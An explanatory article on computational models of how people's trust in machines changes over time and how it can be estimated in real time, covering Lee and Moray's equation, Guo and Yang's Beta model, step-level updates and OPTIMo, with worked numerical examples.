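# Computational models of changing trust in machines, and estimating trust in real time

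## What does it mean to track a person's trust in a machine over time?

People who work with a machine revise their trust in it as they watch it succeed and fail. Computational models of trust describe these revisions mathematically. Trust estimation uses such a model to infer how much a person trusts the machine while they are working with it, from evidence such as their actions, their gaze or the machine's recent record. Researchers have studied supervisors of drones and robots, drivers of partly automated cars and people who take advice from software. In an early example from 1992, John Lee and Neville Moray asked volunteers running a simulated pasteurisation plant to rate their trust after every trial, and fitted an equation to the ratings. Researchers hope that a machine with a good estimate could adjust itself, for instance by showing more of its evidence to a user who trusts it too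 little.

*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) used data from 39 people who had each supervised four simulated drones. The participants steered with a joystick and searched the drones' photographs for threats, but they could open only one of the two displays at a time. An automatic detector issued alerts about the photographs, though it could raise false alarms or miss real threats. The experimenters set its reliability at 70, 80 or 90%. Participants who checked an alert against the photographs lost time for steering, while those who accepted it unchecked risked repeating the detector's mistakes. They rated their trust after each of 100 trials, which took about an hour in total.

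### Trust, reliance, compliance and calibration

Following a 2004 article by John Lee and Katrina See, Guo and Yang define trust as a person's attitude that a machine will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could come to harm. Others have defined it as an expectation, or as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) sets out several of these definitions and repeats Lee and See's warning that research may go wrong if it treats trust as the same thing as an intention, a belief or a behaviour.

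A person relies on a machine by letting it act or by using its output. Compliance is narrower and means following a specific recommendation or alert. In the drone task in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024), a detector shows a red bar when it finds a threat and a green bar when it finds none. A participant who reports a threat because the bar is red complies with the alert, while one who keeps steering and never opens the photographs relies on the detector. Some researchers define the terms differently. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, compliance is the share of the machine's "target present" verdicts that the screener confirms, and reliance is the share of its "target absent" verdicts that the screener accepts. The broader definition of reliance suits robots and cars better, because much of what they do involves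 no alert.

Reliance can change while trust stays the same. A drone supervisor might rate her trust in the detector at 80 out of 100 all afternoon. While the steering is easy, she opens the photographs after every green bar because she has time. When the steering becomes hard, she stops checking, so her reliance rises sharply even though her trust has not changed.

Workload may have influenced reliance on automation more than trust did in a US Army study. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, had 17 military aviators perform four simulated flight tasks at once in trials of about five minutes. The aviators could switch on automation for any task at will, or do so when a prompt appeared. They were more likely to follow a prompt when their workload was higher: their workload ratings averaged 20.78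 when they complied and 15.85 when they did not. Their answers to a trust questionnaire after each trial predicted neither whether they complied nor how long they left the automation running. With 17 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest link. But Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the literature and found that the correlation across people between trust and actual use of automation was, on average, quite low. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (2026) also points out that two people can both decide to rely on an aid when only one of them considers it trustworthy.

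Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do. Overtrust is more trust than the machine's abilities warrant, and undertrust is less. *Towards Trust-Aware Human-Automation Interaction* (Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass, 2020) gives an example of overtrust from March 2018, when a Tesla on autopilot hit a concrete barrier and its owner was killed. According to the company, the driver had time to intervene and did nothing. A distracted driver would also have done nothing, so the inaction alone does not show how much he trusted the car. An example of undertrust is a drone supervisor who rechecks every alert from a 90% reliable detector and loses time for little gain.

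Calibration is harder to measure than to define. On a slider from "not at all" to "completely", no point marks the right amount of trust in a detector that errs one time in five. Behaviour is only a rough guide to calibration. The Army aviators used the automation about as much when it was 70% reliable as when it was 90% reliable. Their trust may have been poorly calibrated, or a five-minute trial may be too short for anyone to notice the difference.

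A widely used scheme by Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir divides trust into three kinds: dispositional trust, which a person brings to machines in general; situational trust, which depends on present circumstances such as workload; and learned trust, which comes from experience with a particular system. Models of changing trust mostly describe learned trust. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues say it changes over hours or days, though in experiments like the drone task all the learning takes place within an hour.

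The models also cover only a person's trust in a machine, not the machine's trust in others. *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics* (Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues, 2026) uses "natural trust" for a person's trust in a robot, as the robot estimates it, and "artificial trust" for the robot's own assessment of whether to trust someone else. For example, a service robot uses artificial trust when it offers to carry the plates because its user often drops them.

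### One questionnaire or many ratings

Most studies of trust in automation have measured it once, with a questionnaire at the end. But two people who report equal trust at one moment can have different histories, as Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) point out in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*. One may be recovering from an early disappointment while the other is losing confidence, and a designer would probably want to treat them differently. In the paper's experiment, 75 people completed 40 picture-recognition trials with an automated aid and adjusted a trust slider after each one. Subtracting each rating from the next gave 39 changes per person, which the researchers could match to known successes or failures of the aid. Participants also filled in two longer questionnaires at the end, of 12 and 8 items, but these could not show how trust changed from trial to trial. Memory and the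 final outcome may also bias ratings given at the end, as Qin, Prugsanapan and colleagues (2026) note in *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference*.

Repeated ratings take people's attention from the task or force them to pause it, as Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025) note in *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*. Their study and that of Qin and colleagues both used a satellite-surveillance task from the same research programme. Qin and colleagues asked participants to rate their trust on a slider every 30 seconds, while Rindfuss and colleagues collected 2,304 observations from 12 people, an average of 192 each. Laboratory volunteers will tolerate this, but a pilot or a driver could hardly do so.

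The wording matters too, because people may rate different things if trust isn't defined for them. Qin and colleagues therefore defined trust for all participants as the attitude that the system would help them reach their goals, given the uncertainty and risk specific to the task. They told participants to consider their feelings towards the system as well as its performance.

One way to reduce the effort of repeated trust ratings is to make them short and optional. In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (Dekarske, Bales and colleagues, 2024), 65 people directed a robot arm aboard a simulated space station, with a trust slider below the camera picture that they could move at any time or ignore. A single slider gives less detail than a long questionnaire, but it takes only a moment to use, and the timing of a rating is a clue to the event that prompted it. If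 someone doesn't touch the slider for five minutes, however, their trust may be steady or they may have forgotten about the slider.

Researchers can also ask people for trust ratings only occasionally and use a model to estimate the rest. To test the model, they compare its estimates with people's actual ratings, usually by root mean square error (RMSE). They take the difference between estimated and reported trust at each trial, square it, average the squares and take the square root. The result is a typical error size on the same scale as the ratings, with large errors counting disproportionately.

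Guo and Yang's model had an average RMSE of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1 when it used each person's ratings from the first ten trials and from every tenth trial afterwards. The error fell to 0.059 with a rating every second trial and rose to 0.085 with one every 25th trial. That difference of 0.026 seems acceptable in exchange for so many fewer interruptions, although Guo and Yang thought a gap of 25 trials was too wide. All such scores treat self-reported trust as the true value, which is open to doubt.

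### A hidden state and a belief about it

Nobody can measure trust directly, so most modellers treat it as a hidden state, a quantity they assume exists and can infer only from its effects. They then need a rule for how the state changes, usually in response to the machine's successes and failures, and an account of how it affects things a machine can record. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, sort these observable measures into self-report, behaviour and physiological signals. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, 2025), for example, models a supervisor watching a formation of robots search for survivors. In the model, the supervisor's trust changes with the formation's performance and affects the supervisor's interventions, which set how widely the robots spread out.

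The remaining part of most models is a belief, which is the machine's probability distribution over the person's possible trust levels. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that a drone supervisor's trust can only be high or low, and that the belief starts with a probability of 0.6 on high. The detector then misses a threat. Under the rule for change, a supervisor with high trust keeps it after a miss with probability 0.7, and one with low trust moves to high with probability 0.1. The probability of high trust becomes 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.46 before the supervisor has done anything.

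Now a green bar appears and the supervisor opens the photographs anyway. Suppose that supervisors do this 30% of the time when their trust is high and 80% of the time when it is low. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, weighs the two explanations:

(0.46 × 0.3) ÷ (0.46 × 0.3 + 0.54 × 0.8) ≈ 0.24

The belief now leans strongly towards low trust. At the next trial the same two steps begin again from 0.24.

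A belief holds more information than a single score. With more than two levels, a belief concentrated on medium trust and a belief that gives every level the same probability can have the same average, but the machine has good evidence in the first case and almost none in the second. Some models, such as the deterministic one used by Williams and colleagues, carry forward a single trust value with no distribution around it.

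The estimate depends heavily on the figures of 30% and 80%. If the supervisor opened the photographs only because the steering had become easy, the calculation would wrongly lower the estimate of her trust. Qin and colleagues note that behaviour may reflect workload, strategy and the constraints of the situation, besides trust. A modeller can add workload as a variable, but must then measure it too. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (2020) points out that there may also be no behaviour to observe when the person is not interacting with the machine. Guo and Yang's model avoids this difficulty by using the machine's record of successes and failures and occasional ratings instead of behaviour. Between ratings, however, it cannot detect a change in trust that the machine's performance did not cause.

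### Estimating, predicting and acting

Estimating trust means inferring its current level, while predicting trust means inferring its future level, which also requires an assumption about how well the machine will perform in the meantime. Hussein and colleagues make a related distinction between offline and online models. A designer sets an offline model's starting values before anyone uses the system, then simulates how trust, reliance and performance would change over time, which helps in choosing between designs. An online model takes in data during use and can track a particular person's trust.

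The literature does not consistently distinguish prediction from estimation. Guo and Yang use the word "prediction", but each of their values is for the trial that has just ended, so it is an estimate of present trust. Rindfuss and colleagues call their model predictive because they tested it on trials they had not used to fit it.

A system that estimates a person's trust must still decide how to respond. If a drone supervisor's trust is low, the display could show how confident the detector is in each alert, or the system could let her make more of the decisions. It might also be best not to intervene, since her doubts may be justified if the detector is wrong three times in ten. Hussein and colleagues list three things a system can adapt: its behaviour, its transparency (how much it shows about its evidence, reasoning and uncertainty) and its level of autonomy. Vinanzi and colleagues report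 that trust models have seldom influenced what a robot does during an interaction, though researchers have recently begun to use them in this way.

A closed-loop test can show whether such adjustments help. In this kind of experiment, the machine acts on its trust estimate while people use it, and researchers compare the results with those of a system that does not. The loop is closed because the machine's adjustment may change the person's trust, which then changes the next estimate. A low RMSE doesn't show that the adjustments help, because a machine can estimate trust accurately and still respond to it badly. For the drones, a closed-loop test would compare the threats found and the steering errors made by two groups of supervisors. One group would use a display that adapted to their estimated trust, and the other would use a display that stayed the same.

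## How does trust change after a machine succeeds or fails?

The simplest models of changing trust start with an initial level of trust and adjust it by a fixed rule after each success or failure by the machine. They take no other input along the way, so they need no sensors and no theory of what a person's behaviour means. Their accuracy depends entirely on how well the rule describes people's reactions to what the machine does.

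### Lee and Moray's equation

According to Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues, Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment with the simulated pasteurisation plant had 60 trials over three days, with trust rated from 1 to 10. In some trials the plant had a fault, so a control delivered more or less than the operator had set. Lee and Moray first fitted ordinary regressions, in which trust depended only on the plant's performance and faults in the current trial. Those regressions could not describe how trust recovered after a fault, so Lee and Moray added values from the previous trial.

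Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, give the coefficients. With the products multiplied out, the equation is:

trust = 0.570 × previous trust + 0.062 × performance − 0.013 × previous performance − 0.740 × fault + 0.296 × previous fault

Performance is a percentage of the best possible. Fault size is coded as 0 when there is no fault, and as 1, 2, 3 or 4 for average errors of 15, 20, 30 or 35%. Statisticians call this kind of equation an autoregressive moving average vector (ARMAV) model.

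Suppose that the plant runs at 80% with no faults. Trust then settles at about 9.1, where the equation gives the same value from one trial to the next. If the largest fault occurs for a single trial and performance, for simplicity, stays at 80%, trust drops by 0.740 × 4, or nearly 3 points, to 6.2. In the next trial the fault has gone and trust climbs back to 8.6, because the positive term for the previous fault cancels much of the loss that would otherwise carry over. Trust then rises more slowly, to 8.8 and 8.9. If the fault persists instead, trust keeps falling in ever smaller steps towards 5.0. In his doctoral dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) likewise found that the effects of both brief and continuing faults were spread over several trials.

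The equation goes back only one trial because, as Moray told Raeth and Reising, values from two or three trials earlier did not improve the fit. Older events still matter, but only through the previous level of trust.

Lee's dissertation reports that a related time-series model accounted for 60.9 to 86.5% of the variance in people's use of three automatic controllers. However, that model predicted use from trust, self-confidence and each person's general bias, so the figures do not show how well the 1992 equation fits ratings of trust.

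The equation can also predict trust above 10, the highest rating anyone can give. If the plant runs at 90% with no faults, trust settles at 10.25. Raeth and Reising had a similar problem when they adapted the equation for fighter pilots, who may face a complete failure of an automated aid. They gave complete failure a code of 5, only one step above the code for a 35% error, partly because much larger codes had proved unworkable in trial runs. Lee thought a code of 5 should mean an error of about 45%. Raeth and Reising also added a term for danger and rescaled the results to keep trust within bounds. They tried the adapted model on an imaginary bombing mission and had no ratings from real pilots to check it against, so its curves only illustrate their assumptions.

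### First-order linear models

Many later models are simpler. In a first-order linear model, trust depends on its previous level and the latest input. One common version moves trust a fixed fraction of the way towards the latest experience:

new trust = (1 − s) × old trust + s × latest experience

Suppose each outcome moves trust a fraction s of the way toward 1 after a success or toward 0 after a failure. If s is 0.1, trust of 0.60 rises to 0.64 after a success or falls to 0.54 after a failure. Gao and Lee's model, which Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues review, has this form, but its input is the person's belief about what the automation can do. The model tracks the person's self-confidence with a second equation of the same kind, and uses the difference between trust and self-confidence to predict whether the person will choose automatic or manual control.

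Akash and colleagues added two more influences. In their model, trust moves towards the latest experience, a weighted average of the person's own past trust, and a fixed expectation the person brought to the interaction. A bad experience therefore lowers trust less when the person has a long history of high trust. But the model needs direct reports of trust, so it cannot estimate trust from behaviour in real time, as Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues point out.

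A weighted average of numbers between 0 and 1 stays between 0 and 1, but other linear rules can leave this range. If each success adds a fixed 0.03, trust of 0.98 becomes 1.01. A random term can also push trust outside the range. OPTIMo, a linear model by Xu and Dudek that also draws on the person's behaviour, has both a constant term and random variation. Modellers can cap values at 0 and 1, but this discards information. Once trust has reached 1, ten more successes don't change it, and the next failure lowers it by the same amount as it would have without them.

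Another weakness of a fixed fraction is that it doesn't account for the person's experience with the machine. With s at 0.1, a failure lowers trust from 0.9 to 0.81 whether it happens on the person's third trial or their three-thousandth. Someone who has used a detector for years probably loses less trust after a single miss than a newcomer does.

### Three regularities, and the timing of failures

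Guo and Yang wanted a rule that fit three patterns from earlier experiments: trust carries over from one moment to the next, failures usually change it more than successes do, and it stabilises as a person gains experience with the same machine.

They cite Lee and Moray for the carry-over, and a very different kind of model also gives it some support. *A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-based Recommendations* used a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict people's trust. When the modellers replaced some of the variables with running totals of past outcomes and changed nothing else, the share of variance that the tree explained in new data rose modestly, from about 65% to 70%.

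Dietrich Manzey and colleagues studied automated decision aids and described a positive feedback loop that starts with a success and a stronger negative one that starts with a failure. Muir and Moray found in 1996 that any sign of incompetence in a simulated control system reduced trust, even when it had no effect on the overall result. Part of the imbalance may be arithmetic, however. The weighted-average rule above gives successes and failures the same weight, but under it someone whose trust is 0.9 loses 0.09 after a failure and gains only 0.01 after a success. When a machine is mostly reliable and trust is already high, larger drops than rises therefore do not prove that people give failures more weight than successes.

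As evidence that trust stabilises, Guo and Yang cite a 2017 analysis by Yang, Unhelkar, Li and Shah, in which the average participant's trust levelled off over about an hour of repeated trials. In their 2026 paper *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams*, Renata and Lee object that researchers commonly assume, from studies lasting hours or days, that trust will converge. They argue that on something like a deep space mission, small disturbances could lead trust to quite different endpoints.

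The timing of a failure also matters. In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) had people operate a robot whose autonomous mode became unreliable for a while at different points in a run. The drops in reliability affected people's trust, as well as how often and when they switched between modes. Drops near the start led to different behaviour from drops in the middle or near the end. Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) point out in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* that a single rating after the run would hide much of this.

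The 2012 study also found, in a regression on many features of the robot, the person and the scenario, that participants' trust was more strongly linked to their own actions than to the robot's performance. This is a difficulty for every model in this section, because a model that uses only the machine's record leaves those actions out.

### The Beta model

Guo and Yang represent trust as a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1. Its shape depends on two positive parameters, alpha and beta. A success adds a weight w_s to alpha, and a failure adds a weight w_f to beta. The estimate of trust is the average of the distribution:

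trust = alpha ÷ (alpha + beta)

This fraction can never leave the range from 0 to 1, so nobody has to cut it off.

If a drone supervisor's alpha is 60, beta is 40, w_s is 20 and w_f is 50, her trust starts at 60 ÷ 100 = 0.60. When the detector gets the next photograph right, alpha rises to 80 and trust rises to 80 ÷ 120 ≈ 0.67. When it then makes a mistake, beta rises to 90 and trust falls to 80 ÷ 170 ≈ 0.47, a drop about three times as large as the earlier gain.

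Her trust becomes much steadier with experience. From the same start, 90 successes and 10 failures bring alpha to 60 + 90 × 20 = 1,860 and beta to 40 + 10 × 50 = 540, so trust is 1,860 ÷ 2,400 = 0.775. One more failure lowers it to 1,860 ÷ 2,450 ≈ 0.759, a drop of less than 0.02, whereas a failure in the first trial would have lowered it by 0.20.

A little algebra shows why. Write D for alpha + beta. Subtracting the old trust from the new gives the size of each step:

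gain after a success = w_s × beta ÷ (D × (D + w_s))

loss after a failure = w_f × alpha ÷ (D × (D + w_f))

D grows with every trial, whatever the outcome. Alpha and beta grow roughly in proportion to D, so the gain and the loss both shrink approximately as 1 ÷ D. In the supervisor's first trial, a failure has a larger effect than a success whenever her trust is above one third. If the two weights were equal, the threshold would be one half. The Beta model therefore allows for both explanations of the imbalance, that people may give failures more weight and that high trust has further to fall.

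In Guo and Yang's model, the sum of alpha and beta determines both how slowly trust changes and how widely a person's ratings are expected to scatter around the estimate. If alpha were 6 and beta 4, the supervisor's trust would still be 0.60, but the distribution would be about three times as wide, and a single failure with a weight of 50 would lower her trust to 0.10. The two roles conflict for someone whose ratings are steady from one trial to the next but who reacts strongly to every failure, so the model does not fit that person well.

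The order of events also doesn't affect final trust in this model, which only adds up successes and failures. A success followed by a failure left the supervisor's trust at 0.47. A failure followed by a success takes it from 0.60 to 0.40 and then to the same 0.47. Early failures cause larger drops at the time, which broadly fits the idea that timing matters, but their timing makes no difference by the end of a run. In Lee and Moray's equation, by contrast, the effect of an early fault fades, while a fault in the last trial counts in full. An experiment that gave two groups the same outcomes in different orders, with trust ratings throughout, could help decide between the two models.

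### Where does trust settle?

The Beta model implies a definite long-run level of trust. Suppose that the machine succeeds with a constant probability r. After a large number of trials n, there have been about r × n successes and (1 − r) × n failures, so

trust ≈ (alpha₀ + r × n × w_s) ÷ (alpha₀ + beta₀ + r × n × w_s + (1 − r) × n × w_f)

where alpha₀ and beta₀ are the starting values. Dividing the top and bottom by n makes the starting values vanish as n grows, which leaves

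long-run trust = r × w_s ÷ (r × w_s + (1 − r) × w_f)

For the supervisor and a 90% reliable detector, this is 18 ÷ (18 + 5) ≈ 0.78. Her trust was close to this value after 100 trials. It would settle at 0.62 with an 80% reliable detector and at 0.48 with a 70% reliable one. The formula reduces to r, the detector's reliability, only when the two weights are equal. Guo and Yang found that w_f was larger than w_s for most participants, so the model predicts a lasting gap between trust and reliability for most people, however much experience they gain.

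Trust ratings and reliability are on different scales, so that gap does not necessarily show undertrust. A person who rates her trust at 0.78 may know that the detector is right nine times in ten. She may keep the top of the scale for machines that never fail, or she may dislike this detector's particular mistakes. A missed threat could do more harm than a false alarm, but the percentage of correct answers counts both errors equally.

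Participants in the drone experiment also rated the detector's reliability after each trial. Those ratings would be a fairer test of whether people underestimate the machine, because they can be compared with its true reliability. Another test, which avoids the problem of scales, is to have one person use detectors of 70, 80 and 90% reliability for long enough. The formula predicts how far apart the three final trust ratings should be if the person's weights stay the same across detectors, an assumption that would also need checking.

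The claim that the starting values disappear is also strong. It implies that two people with the same weights will eventually trust a machine equally, even if one trusted it much more at first. Renata and Lee's doubts about convergence apply directly to this prediction, and a one-hour experiment is probably too short to settle whether it is right.

### How well does the Beta model fit?

The model has four numbers to estimate for each person: the two starting values and the two weights. Guo and Yang first found the values that best fitted each earlier participant's ratings. From the combinations that were common, they made a reasonable first guess for a new participant, then refined it with that person's own ratings. They refitted the model after each new rating, so the estimated curve could jump at that point.

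Guo and Yang tested the model by treating each of the 39 drone supervisors in turn as the newcomer and learning from the other 38. With a rating every tenth trial, the model's average RMSE was 0.072, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's equation and 0.139 for OPTIMo. Both differences were statistically significant. However, Guo and Yang had removed every input except the machine's performance from the other two models, which put OPTIMo in particular at a disadvantage.

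The improvement over Lee and Moray's equation is about three points on a scale of 100. Guo and Yang attribute it mainly to the Beta model's shrinking steps, because most people's ratings moved about at first and then levelled off, as the model predicts. The data came from the same experiment in which Yang and her co-authors had found that trust stabilises, which favoured a model designed to level off. The error also varied a good deal between people (standard deviation 0.053), and the model fitted some kinds of participant much better than others.

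More frequent ratings improved the estimates, but asking for more ratings at the start helped little. When Guo and Yang kept the later ratings ten trials apart and increased the opening ratings from 5 to 40, the error fell only from 0.076 to 0.068. Ten opening ratings followed by one every fifth trial gave an error of 0.064 with about 28 ratings in total, compared with about 46 for the schedule with 40 opening ratings. The scores cover slightly different sets of trials, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a designer who can ask for only a limited number of ratings should spread them out.

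### Updating trust during a task

The Beta model changes its estimate only when a task ends, but a robot arm carrying a heavy tile across a room may alarm the person beside it long before then. In *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales*, Dagdanov, Andrejević and colleagues (2024) therefore update alpha and beta at every step of the robot's movement.

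The model scores each step with a reward function, which a neural network learns from demonstrations in which a person guides the robot arm through the task by hand. Scores range from −1 to 1 and are higher for movements that resemble the demonstrations. If a score is above a threshold, the model multiplies it by the success weight and adds the result to alpha. If it is below the threshold, the model adds to beta an amount that grows with the score's magnitude. A discount factor reduces the influence of earlier steps. The weights, threshold, discount factor and starting values come from fitting the model to trust ratings that the person gives at the end of each task.

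The test involved one participant, a 25-year-old man who had technical experience with robots. The arm had to carry a tile past an obstacle in 20 steps. The fitted weights were 3.79 for successes and 4.54 for failures, a much smaller imbalance than in the drone supervisor's example. Dagdanov and colleagues then held the model fixed and compared it with Guo and Yang's over five more tasks.

| Task | Trust that the participant reported | Error of the Beta model updated after each task | Error of the model updated at each step |
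|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moderate distrust | 5.6 | 9.3 |
| 2 | Moderate distrust | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | High distrust | 19.2 | 8.9 |
| 4 | High distrust | 18.6 | 3.5 |
| 5 | High distrust | 18.2 | 0.2 |

On average, the step-by-step model was off by 4.6 percentage points and the older model by 12.3, but the older model was closer in the first two tasks, when the robot succeeded. The five ratings took only two values, which the researchers had converted to 30% and 10%. A model that dropped to the lower value after the first failure would have matched all five.

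The method is appealing because it estimates how trust changes during a task, but the study has no measurements to check those changes against. In the first task, estimated trust fell from 16% to below 10% by the tenth step and then rose to 21% at the end. The participant rated his trust only after the last step, so nobody knows whether it dipped in the middle. The model also counts every step as new evidence, which makes its estimates more certain than they should be. Twenty steps of one smooth movement are closely related, and a person watching them probably doesn't learn twenty separate things about the robot. Dagdanov and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution narrows with each step and suggest that its width should depend on the context as well as the number of updates.

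### When reliability changes or the outcome comes late

Guo and Yang assume that the machine's reliability is constant, that every outcome is either a success or a failure, and that the person learns the outcome immediately. Dagdanov and colleagues relax the second assumption, but their robot's abilities stayed fixed while they fitted and tested the trust model.

A model that becomes steadier with experience has a serious problem when a machine's reliability changes. The supervisor's trust was 0.775 after 100 trials. Suppose a software update then breaks the detector, and it gets ten photographs in a row wrong. Beta rises from 540 to 1,040, but her estimated trust falls only to 0.64, which is still higher than when she started. A real supervisor would surely have stopped trusting the detector by then. A new rating from her would cause the model to be refitted, but it has only one pair of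 weights for the whole session, so fitting her sudden distrust would also change how it weighs the 100 trials before the update.

An obvious remedy is to discount old evidence by multiplying alpha and beta by a number slightly below 1 before each update. If that number is 0.95 and the weights are as before, alpha + beta levels off at around 460 while the detector is 90% reliable, instead of growing without limit. Ten straight failures then lower trust from 0.78 to about 0.32. However, trust never fully stabilises, since a single failure lowers it by about 0.08 even after years of use. The size of the discount reflects an assumption about how quickly people come to regard their past experience as out of date.

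People may change their trust in a machine quickly. In *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024), people in virtual reality watched a simulated robot whose reliability could change, and judged it before they had enough evidence. By contrast, the trust estimate from an undiscounted Beta model hardly changes late in a session, even after strong evidence.

In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues had participants identify the dominant colour in a display over 300 trials, with recommendations from an automated aid whose reliability changed. When the aid's reliability fell from 100% to 50%, trust began high and declined. When reliability rose from 50% to 100%, trust also declined. In a second experiment, reliability rose from 70% to 100% and trust increased. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that trust is hard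 to recover after a bad start, and recommend that people not begin using an automated system until it is reliable enough.

The Beta model can reproduce part of this pattern. If reliability changed at a constant rate and every participant resembled the drone supervisor, with initial trust of 0.60, a rise from 50% to 100% would give 225 successes and 75 failures. Trust would end at 0.55, below where it began, because the later successes would not make up for the early failures. A rise from 70% to 100% would give 255 successes and 45 failures, and trust would end at 0.69. But the model also predicts that the group with falling reliability will finish at 0.55, the same as the group whose aid improved from 50%, because the totals are the same. It seems unlikely that people who have just watched an aid decline to 50% reliability would trust it as much as people who have just watched it become perfect.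 If they do not, the model needs a discount on older outcomes or some other way to give recent ones more weight.

Models must also handle outcomes that people learn about late. Guo and Yang describe a home robot that reminds an elderly person of a medical appointment. The doctor has moved the appointment, but the robot has failed to update the calendar, and the person finds out only on arriving at the doctor's office. The robot failed when it gave the reminder, but trust could not fall until the visit. A model that had counted the reminder as a success would have to remove the weight it added to alpha and add the failure weight to beta, with both changes taking effect from the time of the visit. This requires a record of when the person learned of each outcome, which is harder to obtain than a record of what the machine did.

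Sometimes people don't learn whether the machine succeeded or failed. Muir and Moray found that people monitored automation less when they trusted it more, and the operators in Lee's dissertation more often checked the controllers they distrusted. The most trusting people are therefore the most likely to overlook a failure. A model that uses the machine's true record will lower its estimate of their trust after each failure, even if they didn't notice it and their trust stayed high.

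## How can a machine infer trust from what a person does?

A model that uses only the machine's record of successes and failures doesn't account for whether the person noticed them. The person's actions can supply some of the missing evidence. To interpret them, the machine needs a description of how trust affects what people do, which *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) calls a trust-behaviour model. The machine applies this model in reverse by observing an action and calculating which levels of trust would have made it likely.

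Intervening, such as by taking the controls from a robot, usually suggests low trust, while complying with a machine's recommendation or delegating a task to it suggests high trust. Someone who responds slowly to advice may doubt it. People also monitor automation less when they trust it. *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* (Jeevanandam and Jain, 2026) lists earlier systems that used such evidence. One was a reconnaissance aid that inferred trust and workload partly from compliance and response time. Another estimated trust in a robot swarm from the supervisor's response time and reliance, together with the robots' performance.

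### One update, step by step

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the machine's belief gives a probability of 0.80 that a drone supervisor has high trust in her detector and 0.20 that she has low trust. The detector then makes a mistake. High trust persists after a failure with probability 0.7, and low trust becomes high with probability 0.1, so the probability of high trust falls to

0.80 × 0.7 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.58

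Next, the detector advises her to report a threat. People follow such advice with probability 0.9 when their trust is high and 0.4 when it is low. If she refuses, Bayes' rule gives

(0.58 × 0.1) ÷ (0.58 × 0.1 + 0.42 × 0.6) ≈ 0.19

If she complies, it gives

(0.58 × 0.9) ÷ (0.58 × 0.9 + 0.42 × 0.4) ≈ 0.76

The refusal changes the belief about twice as much as the compliance does. A refusal is six times as likely under low trust as under high trust, while compliance is only 2.25 times as likely under high trust as under low. Even people with little trust follow advice fairly often, so it would take more than two acts of compliance to offset one refusal.

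A modeller has to estimate the 0.9 and the 0.4 from people whose trust is known in some other way, usually from ratings. If the figures come from other users, someone who follows almost any advice will appear to trust the machine.

### OPTIMo

Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek's Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model (OPTIMo), published in 2015, applies the same two steps to a continuous scale of trust. Xu's doctoral thesis, *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (2016), describes it in full. The model estimates the trust of a supervisor who watches a robot work and occasionally takes over. In Xu's main test, the robot was a simulated drone that used its camera to follow boundaries such as a coastline or a highway.

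OPTIMo is a dynamic Bayesian network, a diagram of probabilistic dependencies that repeats at each time step. It divides the interaction into short windows, typically of three seconds, and uses six quantities in each:

- trust, a hidden number from 0 to 1;
- the robot's performance, from 0 if it fails to find the boundary throughout the window to 1 if it never fails;
- intervention, which is 1 if the supervisor steers at any point in the window and 0 otherwise;
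- external cause, which is 1 if the supervisor has a reason to steer that has nothing to do with trust, such as a switch to a new boundary;
- a button press reporting that trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same, if there is one;
- a trust rating from 0 to 1, if there is one.

(Xu's formal definition of performance counts failures, but his worked examples treat 1 as good performance, as here.)

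Trust changes from one window to the next according to the rule

expected trust = previous trust + constant + a × performance + d × (performance − previous performance)

The new level of trust follows a normal distribution centered on this value, with a standard deviation of 0.005. Xu cuts the distribution off at 0 and 1 and rescales what remains, so trust stays within that range.

For one participant, the constant was −0.0089, a was 0.0153 and d was 0.0029. His trust therefore rose by 0.0064 in each window while the robot performed well, so about three minutes of faultless flying would raise it from 0.5 to 0.9. It fell by 0.0118 in the first window of a failure and by 0.0089 in each further one. Unlike in the Beta model, the steps do not shrink with experience.

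A second formula links trust to interventions. For the same participant it was

probability of intervening = S(131.2 − 157.1 × trust − 9,887 × change in trust + 83.84 × external cause)

S is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 for zero, almost 1 for large positive numbers and almost 0 for large negative ones.

If this man's trust is steady and there is no external cause, the formula gives a probability of 0.996 that he will intervene when his trust is 0.80, but only 0.004 when it is 0.87. The probability falls sharply around a trust level of about 0.84. But the change in trust can outweigh the level. A drop of only 0.004 makes an intervention nearly certain even when trust is close to 1, while a rise of 0.0064 makes one very unlikely even when trust is 0.5. An intervention therefore mainly indicates that his trust has just fallen, and is much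 weaker evidence of how high it is.

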